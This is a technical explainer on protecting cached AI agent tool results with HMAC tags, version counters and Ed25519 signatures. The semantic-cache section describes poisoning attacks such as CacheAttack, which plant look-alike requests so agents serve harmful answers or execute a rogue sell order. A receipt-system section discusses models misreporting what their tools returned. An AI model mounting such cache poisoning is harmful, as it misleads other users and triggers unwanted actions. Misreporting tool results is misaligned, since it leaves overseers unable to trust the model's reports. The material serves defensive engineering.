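If the runtime joins the tool name, version and supplier number without separators, version 1 with supplier 14417 and version 11 with supplier 4417 both become `get_supplier114417`. A tag that the runtime made for supplier 14417 under version 1 would therefore also be valid for supplier 4417 once the tool reached version 11.

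AWS made this mistake in the first version of its request signing. Colin Percival found it, according to Huynh and Kerssens's *Security Evaluation on Amazon Web Services' REST API Authentication Protocol*. In Latacora's illustration, a request to create a widget named `iddqdUnsafetrue` has the same signature as a request to create a widget named `iddqd` with the option `Unsafe` set to true. Anyone who could choose a widget's name and have the request signed could also turn on the option. PyCryptodome's *TupleHash128* page gives a banking example in which a deposit of 100 for a user called `000joe` produces the same string as a deposit of 100000 for `joe`. *Parsing ambiguities in authentication and key establishment protocols* (Chen and Mitchell, 2010) found that attacks of this type applied to protocols in several international standards.

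The remedy is to write the length of each field in front of it. The two inputs then become

- `12:get_supplier1:15:14417`
- `12:get_supplier2:114:4417`

A program can always find where each field ends by reading from the left, so different lists of fields never produce the same string. NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions* specifies a binary version of this encoding and uses it to give ("abc", "d") and ("ab", "cd") different hashes. A separator such as a comma also works, but only if no field can contain it.

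JSON, the text format most tools use for their results, causes the opposite problem, because the same data can have many byte forms. `{"id":4417}` and `{"id": 4417}` mean the same thing, but the space gives them different tags. Programs can also list the fields in a different order, or write the same character or decimal number in more than one way. Canonical serialization means always using the same byte form for each value. It is hard to do correctly for arbitrary JSON, and Latacora recommends avoiding it where possible by tagging the exact bytes the program sends or stores.

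The result needs no canonical form, because the runtime stores the bytes it tagged and checks those same bytes before parsing them. The arguments do need one, because the model writes each request afresh and the runtime must compute the same hash for equivalent requests. The Model Context Protocol's *request_state* page describes the function that the protocol's official Python software uses for this. It writes JSON without spaces, escapes every non-ASCII character and can sort the field names. If two equivalent requests still produce different hashes, the only consequence is an unnecessary tool call.

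Checking one form of the data and using another can be much worse. Latacora describes a flaw that Kelby Ludwig found in software for SAML, a standard for logging in to many services with one account. An attacker could put a comment in the middle of a user name. The code that checked the signature removed the comment and read the whole name, but the code that logged the user in stopped at the comment, so the attacker was logged in under a shorter name than the one that was signed. A runtime that parses exactly the bytes it has checked avoids this.

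### One entry from write to read

At 10:00 the runtime receives the record for supplier 4417 from the supplier database. It concatenates the eight fields from the table, each prefixed with its length, into a message *M* that begins `12:tool-cache/2` `8:payments` `12:get_supplier`. It then computes *t = HMAC(K, M)* and stores a short identifier for *K*, followed by *t* and *M*, under the usual cache key. Computing an HMAC over a record this size takes microseconds.

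At 10:20 the second invoice arrives and the model proposes `get_supplier(id=4417)` again. The runtime then works through these steps:

1. Fetch the stored bytes from Redis.
2. Use the identifier to select the key, recompute the tag over *M*, and compare it with the stored tag.
3. Split *M* into its fields and check the format name and version.
4. Check that the current time falls between the creation and expiry times.
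5. Work out the tenant, tool name, tool version and argument hash from the request the model has just made, and compare them with the stored fields.
6. Parse the supplier record, check it against the tool's schema and add it to the context.

If any step fails, the runtime discards the entry, reports the failure, and queries the supplier database as though the cache had been empty.

If the attacker at the supplier website changed 0193 to 7720, the runtime computes a different tag in step 2 and rejects the entry. If the attacker instead copied supplier 5120's record into the entry, the tag is valid but the argument hash is wrong, so the entry fails at step 5. If the attacker removed the Redis expiry, the entry fails at step 4 from 11:00 on.

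The comparison in step 2 should take the same time whatever the stored tag contains. An ordinary comparison stops at the first byte that differs, so it takes slightly longer when more of the opening bytes are right. An attacker who could measure that difference could find the 32-byte tag one byte at a time, with at most 256 guesses per byte, or 8,192 in total, instead of an infeasible number. Huynh and Kerssens saw an indication that timing attacks might be possible against AWS's current request signing, but still judged it secure in practice. Timing the runtime's comparison through a shared Redis server would also be difficult, but programming languages provide a constant-time comparison function, and using it takes no extra effort.

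Parsing comes last because attackers can target the parser itself, as with the LangGraph flaw that let stored bytes run code. Before checking the tag, the runtime should read only what it needs to select a key. Körbächer gives the same advice for `requestState`. The runtime should not take the algorithm from the entry either, since an attacker could then specify a weak one. The Model Context Protocol's Python software does not allow an algorithm name in its `requestState` strings and instead includes a format version in the data the tag covers.

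That software follows nearly the same order as the steps above. It checks the tag first, then the version, the times, the request, the service that issued the string and the user. The client receives the same error message for every failure, and only the server's log records the reason. The Model Context Protocol's software accepts a string only if the current time is *before* its expiry. This check also rejects a string whose expiry is "not a number", a special value in some programming languages for which every comparison is false. A program that instead rejected entries only when the current time was past their expiry would accept an entry with that value.

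### Checking which fields the tag covers

A correct HMAC doesn't protect data that the developer left out of it, and such omissions are easy to miss. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NabaOS, a system designed to catch models that misreport what their tools returned. For every tool call, the runtime uses HMAC to make a receipt, which is a tagged record of the call and its result. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key. It answers the user and labels each factual claim with its type of evidence and the receipt that supports it. A separate program looks up the receipt, checks its tag and compares the claim with the recorded data. If an email search returned three messages and the model reports five, the program flags the claim.

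Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in four languages, of which 1,200 contained a deliberately inserted error. NabaOS detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a tool had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers and added less than 15 milliseconds per response.

The overall figure of 91% is harder to accept. The benchmark has the same number of cases for each of its six types of error, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, 87.2%. The benchmark also covers only errors in the model's answers. Basu did not alter any receipts, so the benchmark does not test how well NabaOS would resist an attacker who can write to its store.

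The printed design has a gap that such an attacker could use. Each receipt contains the number of results and a set of extracted facts, such as the sender and subject of an email. The checking program compares the model's claims with these two fields. But the formula computes the tag from five other fields: the receipt's identifier, the tool name, the hash of the input, the hash of the output and the time. Changing the result count or the facts would therefore leave the tag valid under the printed formula, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate it.

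If the payments company used such receipts, an attacker could change the account number in the extracted facts from 0193 to 7720 without invalidating the tag. The program would then verify a claim that the account ends in 7720 and flag the correct number as an error. The tag does cover the hash of the output, so a program that still had the original output could check it against that hash and extract the facts again. However, the program Basu describes compares claims directly with the stored fields. The actual software may cover more than the printed formula does, but a developer who copied the formula would leave the extracted facts unprotected.

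An automated test can find such gaps more reliably than reading the code, especially after several developers have added fields. The test takes a valid entry, changes one stored field at a time and confirms that the runtime rejects every altered version. It should go through whatever fields the entry contains instead of a fixed list, so that it also covers fields added later. The format in the supplier example makes these gaps less likely because the tag covers all of *M*, and the runtime reads nothing else except the key identifier and the tag. Changing the key identifier only makes the runtime check the entry with the wrong key.

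### Keeping and replacing the key

The key has to be random. An attacker who can read Redis has many messages with their tags, and can test possible keys against them on another machine without the runtime detecting it. If the key were a made-up password, the search might take a few hours. Sönmez Turan and Brandão require at least 128 bits from an approved random generator, which makes such a search infeasible, and they forbid using the same key for any other purpose. The Model Context Protocol's Python software rejects keys shorter than 32 bytes.

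The company must also keep the key from everyone in its table of writers who doesn't need it. The worst place for the key is the configuration file that contains the Redis password, since anyone who reads that file could then both write entries and tag them. A secrets manager, a service that releases keys only to approved programs, is better. The runtime can fetch the key at startup and keep it in memory. A tool running inside the runtime's process could still read it there, so the company should run tools it doesn't fully trust in a separate process.

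A single-process runtime doesn't need to store the key. By default, the Model Context Protocol's Python software generates a new key at startup and keeps it only in memory, so the process rejects anything tagged before a restart or by another process. A runtime that handles its cache key this way has to run its tools again after a restart, which is often acceptable.

If several processes share the cache, they need the same key, and replacing it takes some care. A process that starts tagging with the new key too early will produce entries that the others reject. The Model Context Protocol's software avoids this with a list of keys, in which the first key makes tags and every key on the list can check them. The company would change the list in three stages and wait for every process to catch up before starting the next:

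1. `[old, new]`: every process learns the new key but still tags with the old one.
2. `[new, old]`: every process tags with the new key and still accepts entries made with the old one.
3. `[new]`: once the last entry made with the old key has expired, an hour later in the supplier example, every process drops the old key.

If the company believes someone has stolen the old key, it should drop the key everywhere immediately. Every entry tagged with that key will then fail the check. Because the cache contains only copies, tool calls will just be slower and more expensive for an hour or so.

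If the reporting service needs to check the supplier records it reads, the company should use public-key signatures instead of sharing the key with it.

### Encrypting the entry as well

If the suppliers' account numbers also have to stay secret, the runtime can use authenticated encryption, which encrypts and tags the data in one operation. The Model Context Protocol's Python software uses a common method called AES-256-GCM. This method's tag can also cover "associated data", which stays readable. The payments runtime could encrypt the supplier record and put the tenant, tool name, argument hash and times in the associated data. The reading steps stay the same, except that the runtime decrypts the record in step 2 and gets nothing back if the tag is wrong.

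AES-GCM also needs a nonce, a value that the runtime must never use twice with the same key. If the runtime reuses one, an attacker may learn something about both records and forge tags. HMAC doesn't need a nonce, so it is the safer choice when the contents aren't secret. Encryption also doesn't hide details such as the size of each entry and how often the runtime reads it.

### Replaying a valid entry

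None of these checks prevents an attacker from putting back an older entry that is still valid. Suppose a fraudster has persuaded a clerk to change supplier 4417's account in the supplier database to the one ending in 7720. The runtime caches this record at 10:00 with a proper tag. At 10:10 the staff discover the fraud, correct the database and delete the cached entry. At 10:15 the runtime caches the correct record. But the fraudster, who has the Redis password, saved a copy of the 10:00 entry and writes it back at 10:16. The entry passes every check because the runtime made its tag, it answers the right request, and it doesn't expire until 11:00, so for the next 44 minutes the company's payments to supplier 4417 go to the fraudster.

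A tag does not prevent replay, in which an attacker presents an old but validly tagged entry as if it were current. Huynh and Kerssens found the same limit in AWS's request signing when they tested it without the encrypted connection that normally protects it. They could not change the signed parts of a request, but they could resend an identical copy within a limited time and AWS would accept it. The specification for `requestState` likewise warns that binding the string to a user, expiry and request limits the opportunity for replay but does not guarantee that a client uses the string only once. If a second use would cause harm, the server has to keep its own record of the strings it has accepted.

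A cache can't adopt that solution because the runtime is supposed to use each entry many times. Instead, the runtime needs to determine whether an entry is still the latest. Shortening the lifetime from an hour to five minutes would help, because the saved entry would have expired before the fraudster put it back. But the fraudster could still replay a more recent entry, and the runtime would query the database up to twelve times as often.

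A version counter closes most of the remaining gap. For each supplier, the company keeps a number that nobody can change with the Redis password, and the runtime includes the current number in the data it tags. The 10:00 entry contains the number 7. When the staff correct the database at 10:10, their software raises the counter to 8. At 10:16 the runtime reads the old entry and finds that its tag is valid, but rejects it because its number doesn't match the counter.

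The software has to raise the counter when it deletes the old entry, not when the runtime stores a new one. Otherwise the fraudster could replay the old entry between 10:10 and 10:15. The counter would also be useless in Redis, even with its own tag, because the fraudster could save an old copy of it and restore it along with the old entry.

The runtime now has to look up the counter on every read, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the tool. For a web search that takes a second or more and costs money, adding a lookup of a few milliseconds is worthwhile. For a supplier record, reading the counter from the supplier database could take almost as long as reading the record itself. The company could instead keep one counter for all its suppliers and have each runtime process fetch it every few seconds. A replay would then work for seconds instead of most of an hour, but every correction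 to one supplier's record would force the runtime to fetch all the other records again.

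## Making sure a cached result answers the request that was made

A cache entry can be genuine, unaltered and up to date but still be the wrong one, such as supplier 5120's record returned for a request about supplier 4417. The payments runtime guards against this by checking the argument hash in each entry against the request, but this check works only if each cached result is reused solely for identical requests. Some caches also reuse results for requests that are not identical so that they can answer more of them, and an attacker can then cause the wrong result to be served without a password or any change to the store.

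### Exact cache keys

An exact cache looks up each entry by a hash of the tool name and arguments, so the requests `{"id":4417}` and `{"id":4418}` have unrelated cache keys. But it also misses harmless variations, so a search for "Paris weather" can't reuse the result of a search for "weather in Paris".

The hash has to cover everything that affects the result. Wu, Ying and colleagues set out rules for caches in software that runs language models, and three of them apply directly to tool results:

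- Two requests should turn into the same bytes only if they mean the same thing.
- Different customers should have different cache keys, for example because the software adds a customer identifier before hashing.
- The hash function should be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash.

Researchers found that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, left the width and height of images out of its cache keys. It hashed only the pixels, so two images with the same pixel data but different shapes had the same key. A tool-result cache has the same fault if its key leaves out something the result depends on, such as the user's permissions or the current date.

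Normalizing requests too aggressively can also give different requests the same cache key. The Model Context Protocol's Python SDK includes the server's URL in the key and deliberately doesn't normalize it, even to remove a trailing slash. Two otherwise identical URLs ending in `?tenant=a` and `?tenant=b` may belong to different customers, and a rule that dropped the query string would treat them as the same URL.

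### A predictable hash in vLLM

Exact matching also fails if an attacker can predict the hash. NIST's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail* describes such a flaw in vLLM's prefix cache, a form of prompt caching. vLLM divides a prompt into blocks, hashes each block together with the previous block's hash, and uses the hashes to find earlier computations it can reuse.

vLLM used Python's built-in hash function for this. In version 3.12, Python changed the hash of `None`, its value for "nothing", to a predictable constant, which made the hashes of whole prompts easier to predict. Someone who knew a prompt in use could then fill the cache with a different prompt that had the same hash. The model would continue from computations for the wrong text.

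The project's GitHub advisory, *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025), rates the severity as low. It estimates that with a cache of 50,000 messages, random hashes would collide about once in a trillion requests. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and Wu, Ying and colleagues deliberately produced collisions in an older version of vLLM for about five cents of computing each.

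vLLM 0.7.2 fixed the flaw by starting the hashes from a value that changes each time the program runs. The advisory noted that a stronger function such as SHA-256 would be the best remedy, but would use more time and memory. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, SHA-256 has been the default since version 0.11. Wu, Ying and colleagues put the added delay at 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token (a token is a word or part of a word), or at most 0.2 milliseconds for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. A tool-result cache hashes one short request per call, so it has no reason to use a weaker function.

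### Matching by meaning

A semantic cache returns a stored answer if the new request has a similar meaning to the old one. It compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a stored request *p* and a new request *q*, the rule is

*match(p, q) = true if sim(f(p), f(q)) ≥ τ, and false otherwise*

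Here *f* is the embedding model, *τ* is the threshold and *sim* is a measure of similarity. The usual measure is cosine similarity, *a · b / (|a| |b|)*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The recommended threshold is 0.8 in GPTCache, the best-known open-source semantic cache, and in Microsoft's Azure service. Amazon's AWS uses 0.75.

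Raising the similarity threshold reduces both wrong and useful matches, but no setting separates the two completely. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that correct and incorrect matches overlap in similarity. "Bank details for supplier 4417" and "Bank details for supplier 4471" differ only in the order of two digits, yet need different answers. "Where do we send Harlow's money?" is worded differently from the first request but may need the same record.

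*From Similarity to Vulnerability* gives a lower bound on the share of cache hits that are wrong. If a stored answer is correct for a share *c* of incoming requests and the cache returns it for a share *h*, at least *1 − c/h* of those hits are wrong. For example, if the answer is correct for 2% of requests and the cache returns it for 5%, at least 60% of the hits are wrong. The bound follows from counting alone, and in this example it falls to zero if the cache returns the answer for 2% of requests or fewer, so it doesn't show that every semantic cache is unsafe.

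The paper's stronger argument is that an embedding must behave in the opposite way to a secure hash. A semantic cache is useful only if small changes in wording barely change the embedding, whereas collision resistance depends on small changes in the input greatly changing the hash. An attacker can therefore look for requests that mean different things to a person but have similar embeddings.

Suppose the payments agent had a tool that looked up suppliers by description, and the runtime cached its results by meaning. Supplier 4417 is called Harlow Fasteners, and the fraudster who owns supplier 5120 registers it as Harlow Fastenings and sends an invoice. The agent looks up "Harlow Fastenings", and the runtime caches and tags the genuine record for 5120, with its account ending in 8852. When Harlow Fasteners next sends an invoice, the agent's lookup could easily be similar enough to the earlier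 one for the runtime to return the record for 5120, and the agent would then pay the fraudster. Comparing argument hashes would prevent this, but it would also reject every other match between differently worded requests, so a developer who wants semantic matching has to leave that check out.

### CacheAttack

*From Similarity to Vulnerability*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests how well an outsider can exploit such matches. In its attack, CacheAttack, the attacker can send requests to a shared agent service, read the answers and time them, but can't write to the cache and doesn't know its embedding model or threshold.

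The attacker sends a request that leads to a harmful answer but has an embedding close to that of a harmless request. The service stores its answer as usual. When another user sends the harmless request, the cache returns the harmful answer. An integrity tag would still be valid, because the service itself produced and stored the entry.

The main experiment used 50 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and two versions of the attack. The hit rate is the share of these questions for which the cache returned the planted entry:

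| Cache | Hit rate, first version | Hit rate, second version |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| AWS Bedrock | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Azure | 88.3% | 86.7% |

Fifty questions is a small sample, but the results are similar across three separate products. On GPTCache, the returned answer contained the harmful content in 81.1% and 77.1% of cases. These figures are slightly lower than the hit rates because the model sometimes refused to write such content.

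Changing the model that writes the answers made little difference. The second version's hit rate on GPTCache ranged from 81.0% to 84.6% across five models. Keeping the embedding model secret is only a partial defence, because requests prepared for one embedding model still worked against another in 50% to 87% of cases.

Another experiment applied the attack to tool use, with tasks adapted from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard benchmark. Each cache entry contained a tool call and its result, and on a hit the agent skipped both the model's reasoning and the tool. The paper reports a hit rate of 90.6%. It also reports that, under attack, the score for tool selection fell from 93.2% to 8.7% and the score for correct answers fell from 87.0% to 3.2%.

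The figures under attack, 8.7% and 3.2%, make sense only as shares of correct tool choices and correct answers, which is how the paper's discussion treats them. The paper defines them as the share of tasks in which the agent used the attacker's tool or returned the attacker's result, but attack success rates that low would contradict the hit rate.

A rough calculation supports this reading for tool selection. If the 9.4% of tasks that missed the planted entry went normally, the agent should have chosen the right tool in about 8.8% of all tasks, which is almost exactly the reported figure. But it should also have answered correctly in about 8.2%, and the paper doesn't explain why it reports only 3.2%. The experiment is good evidence that the attack usually replaced the tool result, but the exact fall in accuracy is less certain.

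The paper's final example is a trading agent with a tool for placing orders. The attacker got the agent to produce a response that included an order to sell 5,000 shares, and GPTCache stored that response. When another user asked about market news, the question matched the planted entry, and the agent sold shares from that user's account. Without the attack, the agent gave cautious advice and placed no order.

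The cache matched requests too loosely, and it also should never have stored an order. If the developers had followed the usual rule against caching commands, a wrong match could still have misled the user, but it could not have sold the shares directly.

### Poisoning answers for many users

Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (2026), studied the same kind of attacker, an ordinary user without write access, and measured whether the victim received the answer the attacker wanted. For each attempt they chose a target question at random and filled the cache with 1,000 other questions that might match it better than the planted one. They made 500 attempts in each setting and used a language model to judge the answers. The ranges below cover three ways of writing the planted question:

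| Cache | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock | 76–87% |
| Alibaba Higress | 77–93% |
| Azure | 85–91% |
| GPTCache | 78–94% |

When the attacker knew which models GPTCache used for matching, the range rose to 86–98%.

Victims could get the planted answer even when they worded the question differently from the attacker. The researchers planted entries for 20 target questions in GPTCache, then tried 20 rewordings of each. On average, 95.7% of the rewordings returned the planted answer. The figure fell to 70.0% when the attacker used knowledge of the matching models, because the planted entry then fitted the exact target more closely and other wordings less well.

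Giving cache entries a short lifetime didn't help much. Entries in Alibaba's service expire after ten seconds by default, but an attacker can resend the planted question each time the entry expires. Wu, Wang and colleagues estimate that keeping one entry in place for a day would cost about 90 cents. Alibaba confirmed the risk and said it would add a warning to its documentation, while AWS and Azure were still investigating when the paper appeared.

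Most of these experiments used caches of model answers, which give an attacker more control than caches of tool results. An attacker can ask a model to write almost anything, but a supplier database returns only the records it contains. To exploit semantic matching of tool results, the attacker needs a genuine result that already helps them, such as their own supplier record or a web page they have written.

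### What the defences cost in reuse

Raising the threshold is the simplest defence, but the three papers that tested it report different results. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that the attack's success hardly changed until the threshold passed 0.95. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* found a gradual decline between 0.75 and 0.90, and Wu, Ying and colleagues found a sharp drop above 0.75. The three papers used different embedding models and different planted requests, so a developer can't simply take a safe threshold from any of them.

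The papers also propose or test other defences:

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost in reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Add a secret salt to every request before computing its embedding | Cuts the hit rate by 9.5 to 21.0 percentage points | Probably small, since all users share the salt |
| Refuse to store requests with unusual text | Catches nearly all planted requests, but about 78% of its alarms are false | Harmless requests that trigger an alarm never enter the cache |
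| Have a small model review every hit | Cuts poisoned hits from 66% to 27% | Loses some good hits and adds 0.2 to 3 seconds |
| Keep a separate cache for each user | Prevents one user from poisoning another's cache | Loses all reuse between users |
| Require an exact match | Prevents matches between differently worded requests | Loses all reuse between differently worded requests |

A salt is a random value that the system keeps secret. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, even the best way of adding one to a semantic cache left the attack's hit rate above 60%. Adding five random tokens to a question moves its embedding only a little. The optional salt in vLLM's prefix cache works much better. vLLM adds it to the hash of the first block, which changes every later hash, so only requests with the same salt can share an entry.

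Screening for unusual text relies on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested this screening, and it performed poorly because many planted requests read like ordinary questions. They propose checking instead whether the cached answer is a likely reply to the question the user just asked. For example, an answer about Mount Fuji would be unexpected after a question about the world's highest mountain.

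The researchers compared the methods by F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect detector scores 1. Screening requests for unusual text scored 0.37 on average, while checking the answer against the question scored between 0.80 and 0.92. They acknowledge that their method is weaker for open-ended questions, since an obscure brand can be a believable answer to a question about the best VR headset. It would be weaker still for supplier records, because an account ending in 8852 is as believable as one ending in 0193.

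*Similarity Is Not Validity* uses a different clue. A planted request contains extra text to produce the harmful answer, and deleting that text usually makes the rest more similar to the victim's request. This could help against attackers who have to add such text, but the fraudster in the supplier example asks only for "Harlow Fastenings", which leaves no extra text to delete.

The model-based review comes from Wu, Ying and colleagues, who tested it on a simulated customer-service system. GPTCache has since added it as an option. The delay it adds matters for tool results because a slow review could take longer than running a web search again.

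Separate caches give much stronger protection. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* recognizes that they rule out this attack between users, but objects to their cost. Wu, Wang and colleagues also argue that semantic caches need to be shared, because one person rarely asks similar questions repeatedly. Neither paper measures how many cache hits a service would lose by separating caches. The loss may be smaller for agents than for chatbots, since an agent often repeats a tool call within a single user's session, as in the example of the two film lists.

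However, separate caches protect users only from each other. The payments agent has one user, the company, but it processes invoices from hundreds of suppliers. When Harlow Fastenings sends an invoice, the agent makes the request on the company's behalf and stores the result in the company's own cache. Separating the suppliers would require a new cache for each invoice, which would remove most of the benefit of caching supplier records.

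Exact matching is therefore the best choice for any result that can determine an action, such as a payment. The payments company would miss almost no chances to reuse supplier records, because a supplier number has only one correct form, and `get_supplier(id=4417)` produces the same cache key however the invoice is worded. Semantic matching would reuse more results for free-text requests such as web searches, and the company could allow it for background reading that has no influence on payments. Even then, it should require exact matches for the customer, date and any other field where a small difference changes the answer.

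### The Model Context Protocol's caching rules

Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a client must not serve a cached response to a request with a different method or different parameters. It also must not cache a response that depended on an answer the user gave partway through the request, because that answer isn't part of the cache key. These rules apply to responses that carry the protocol's caching hints, which include lists of tools and the contents of resources. They don't cover the results of tool calls, so a developer who caches `get_supplier` has to apply similar rules themselves.

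The protocol also lets a client reuse a "private" response only within the same authorization context, so a request with a different access token needs a different cache. By default, the official Python software keeps even "public" responses in separate partitions of the cache, although the protocol lets anyone receive them.

The developer gives each user a partition label, which should come from a verified credential such as a login token. The documentation warns against taking the label from the request, since an attacker could then supply another user's label. It also warns developers who turn on sharing that they are trusting every server to label its data correctly. A server that marks one customer's data "public", by mistake or on purpose, would expose it to other customers.

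None of these rules requires the client to check that a stored response is unchanged. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced the hints, describes the risk of a server setting too long a lifetime as minimal. The final specification adds warnings about sharing and access control, but none about tampering with the store. The same version of the protocol does require integrity protection for `requestState` when changing it could affect what the server does.

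The gap matters little while the client keeps responses in its own memory, which is the Python software's default. But a developer can move them to a shared store such as Redis, where anyone with write access could change a tool's description or a resource's contents before the agent reads them. Clients can also undo each other's updates by accident. For example, one may remove an outdated entry just before another, which hasn't heard about the change, writes it back. The Python documentation describes this risk as acceptable because the software limits every entry's lifetime to 24 hours. A day is too long to keep using a supplier's old bank details, so a company that stored them this way would need its own tags and version counter.

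## Choosing who signs a tool result

An integrity tag is enough if only the payments runtime checks it. If the reporting service also checks entries, the runtime should use public-key signatures instead. But the runtime's operators could sign a false record themselves, so an auditor investigating them needs a signature from someone they do not control.

### How an Ed25519 signature works

Many of the receipt formats proposed for AI agents use the Ed25519 signature scheme. The signer keeps a private key of 32 random bytes and gives out a public key, also 32 bytes. A signature is 64 bytes, however long the message is.

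The scheme relies on a function *P* that turns a number into a public value. *P* is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and it preserves addition, so *P(a + b) = P(a) + P(b)*. The signer first hashes the private key to get two secrets, a number *s* and a string *p*, and computes the public key *A = P(s)*. Signing a message *M* then takes four steps:

1. Hash *p* and *M* together to get a secret number *r*.
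2. Compute *R = P(r)*.
3. Hash *R*, *A* and *M* together to get a number *k*.
4. Compute *S = r + k × s*, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed large prime.

The signature consists of *R* and *S*, at 32 bytes each. A verifier repeats step 3 to get *k* and checks that

*P(S) = R + k × A*

A genuine signature passes because *P(r + k × s)* equals *P(r) + k × P(s)*. If an attacker changes 0193 to 7720, *k* changes and the two sides no longer match. The attacker would need *s* to make a new *S* for the altered record, and could get *s* from the public key only by reversing *P*. The verifier doesn't have *s* either, so it can't forge a signature.

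The signer must never use the same *r* for two different messages. Otherwise, anyone who saw both signatures could subtract one *S* from the other and solve for the secret: *s = (S<sub>1</sub> − S<sub>2</sub>) / (k<sub>1</sub> − k<sub>2</sub>)*. Some other schemes take *r* from a random number generator, so a faulty generator can expose the private key. Ed25519 avoids this by computing *r* from the message.

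The payments runtime can sign the same length-prefixed fields that it would otherwise tag, and the steps for reading an entry stay the same apart from the check itself:

| | HMAC with SHA-256 | Ed25519 |
|---|---|---|
| Writer holds | A secret key, usually 32 bytes | A 32-byte private key |
| Reader holds | The same secret key | A 32-byte public key |
| Size added to each entry | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |
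| Who can forge an entry | The writer and every reader | The writer only |

A signature takes longer to make and check than a tag, but still well under a millisecond on an ordinary laptop. Like a tag, it doesn't prevent replay, so the runtime still needs the expiry time and the version counter.

### Who should hold the private key

The runtime is the obvious signer, but three other components could sign tool results instead. A gateway between the runtime and the tools could sign each result as it passes through. The tool's own server could sign what it returns. The third option is a gateway running on attested hardware, meaning a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

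The table shows how well each signature protects against four attackers who want to pass off a false result as genuine. "Exposes" means a later check can detect the false result, although the agent may already have acted on it.

| Signer | Someone who can write to the cache | Attacker in the runtime | Dishonest operator | Attacker in the tool's server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's runtime | Stops | No protection | No protection | No protection |
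| Gateway run by the same operator | Stops | Exposes | No protection | No protection |
| Tool's own server | Stops | Exposes | Exposes | No protection |
| Gateway on attested hardware | Stops | Exposes | Exposes, unless the operator can physically tamper with the machine | No protection |

An attacker who controls the runtime can mislead the agent no matter who signs the result, by skipping the signature check and putting any text into the model's context. But if the gateway or the tool's server holds the private key, this attacker can't produce a signed copy of the false record for an auditor. An attacker inside the tool's server can supply false data before anyone signs it, so every signature in the last column would be valid.

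The first column assumes that the signer signs each result before it enters the cache and that the runtime checks the signature after reading the result back. A gateway with its own cache could easily get this wrong by signing entries after it reads them from the cache, which would put a valid signature on any poisoned entry.

Most existing schemes sign on the operator's side. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) surveys seven receipt systems for agents and describes six in which the agent, its platform or a gateway the operator controls signs. NabaOS, which uses HMAC in the runtime, has the same limit. The seventh, Signet, lets the tool's server sign its responses with its own Ed25519 key. The paper's comparison table contradicts its text by marking Signet as having no signing by the receiving service.

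### When a key in the runtime is enough

A key held by the runtime is enough for the payments company as described so far. The company itself runs the agent, the supplier database and the cache. The attackers it worries about, the reporting service and the supplier website, can't reach the runtime's memory. A signature from the database would take more work and give no better protection against either of them.

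The payments company needs a signer other than the runtime if the people who run the agent might have a reason to mislead the company. Suppose it hires a contractor to run the agent and subscribes to a directory company that maintains the supplier records. One of the contractor's employees changes 0193 to 7720 in a record and signs it with the runtime's private key. When the payments company complains, the contractor can produce a correctly signed record and blame the directory. The contractor couldn't do this if the directory had signed its own records, because the contractor would have no record ending in 7720 with the directory's signature.

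The directory's signature should cover the request and the times as well as the record, for the same reasons a tag should. The directory won't have some other fields the cache needs, such as the contractor's internal tenant name or its version counter, so the runtime can store the directory's signed result unchanged and add its own tag over the whole entry.

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes a general system in which tools sign their results. Each tool has its own key pair, so someone who steals one private key can't sign for the other tools. The caller signs each request together with an identifier for the policy that governs it. The receiving side checks the signature and the policy before running the tool. The service then signs the result, and the caller checks that signature before accepting it. Adapters of 200 to 500 lines each connect the system to nine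 agent frameworks.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system caught every violation in 174 test cases and raised no false alarms. One would expect this from a check that rejects anything that lacks a valid signature or violates the policy, but the tests don't show that signed results are true. The researchers' threat model includes attackers who steal a component's private key, and they rely on policy to limit what those attackers can do with it. A policy can prevent a stolen directory key from authorizing a payment, but it can't determine whether supplier 4417's account ends in 7720.

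The checks also run inside the calling program by default, and the paper excludes attacks that corrupt the checking code. A contractor who controls the runtime could therefore turn off the agent-side check, although the tool's server would still check every incoming request.

Checking a result when it arrives protects the connection between the tool and the runtime, but not the cache. If the runtime verifies the directory's signature at 10:00 and stores only the record, it has nothing to check at 10:20. A companion paper shows how such an error can spread. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, describe a hash chain over everything that enters an agent's context:

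*H<sub>n+1</sub> = SHA-256(H<sub>n</sub> ‖ σ ‖ result)*

Here *H<sub>n</sub>* is the previous hash and *σ* is the signature on the request. The chain detects changes made to a result after the runtime adds it. If the runtime reads the false record from the cache and adds it, the chain protects that record, including the account number ending in 7720, from later changes.

### Getting the right public key and revoking a stolen one

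A signature is useful only if the verifier has the right public key. An attacker who can replace the directory's public key with their own can sign any record, and the runtime will accept it. The worst place for the public key is in the cache entry, next to the signature. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a draft specification for signed records about agents, forbids verifiers from trusting a key carried in a receipt unless an independent source confirms it. The draft calls a signature that verifies under an attacker's key "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance. Farley added the rule after public testing of an earlier version exposed the problem.

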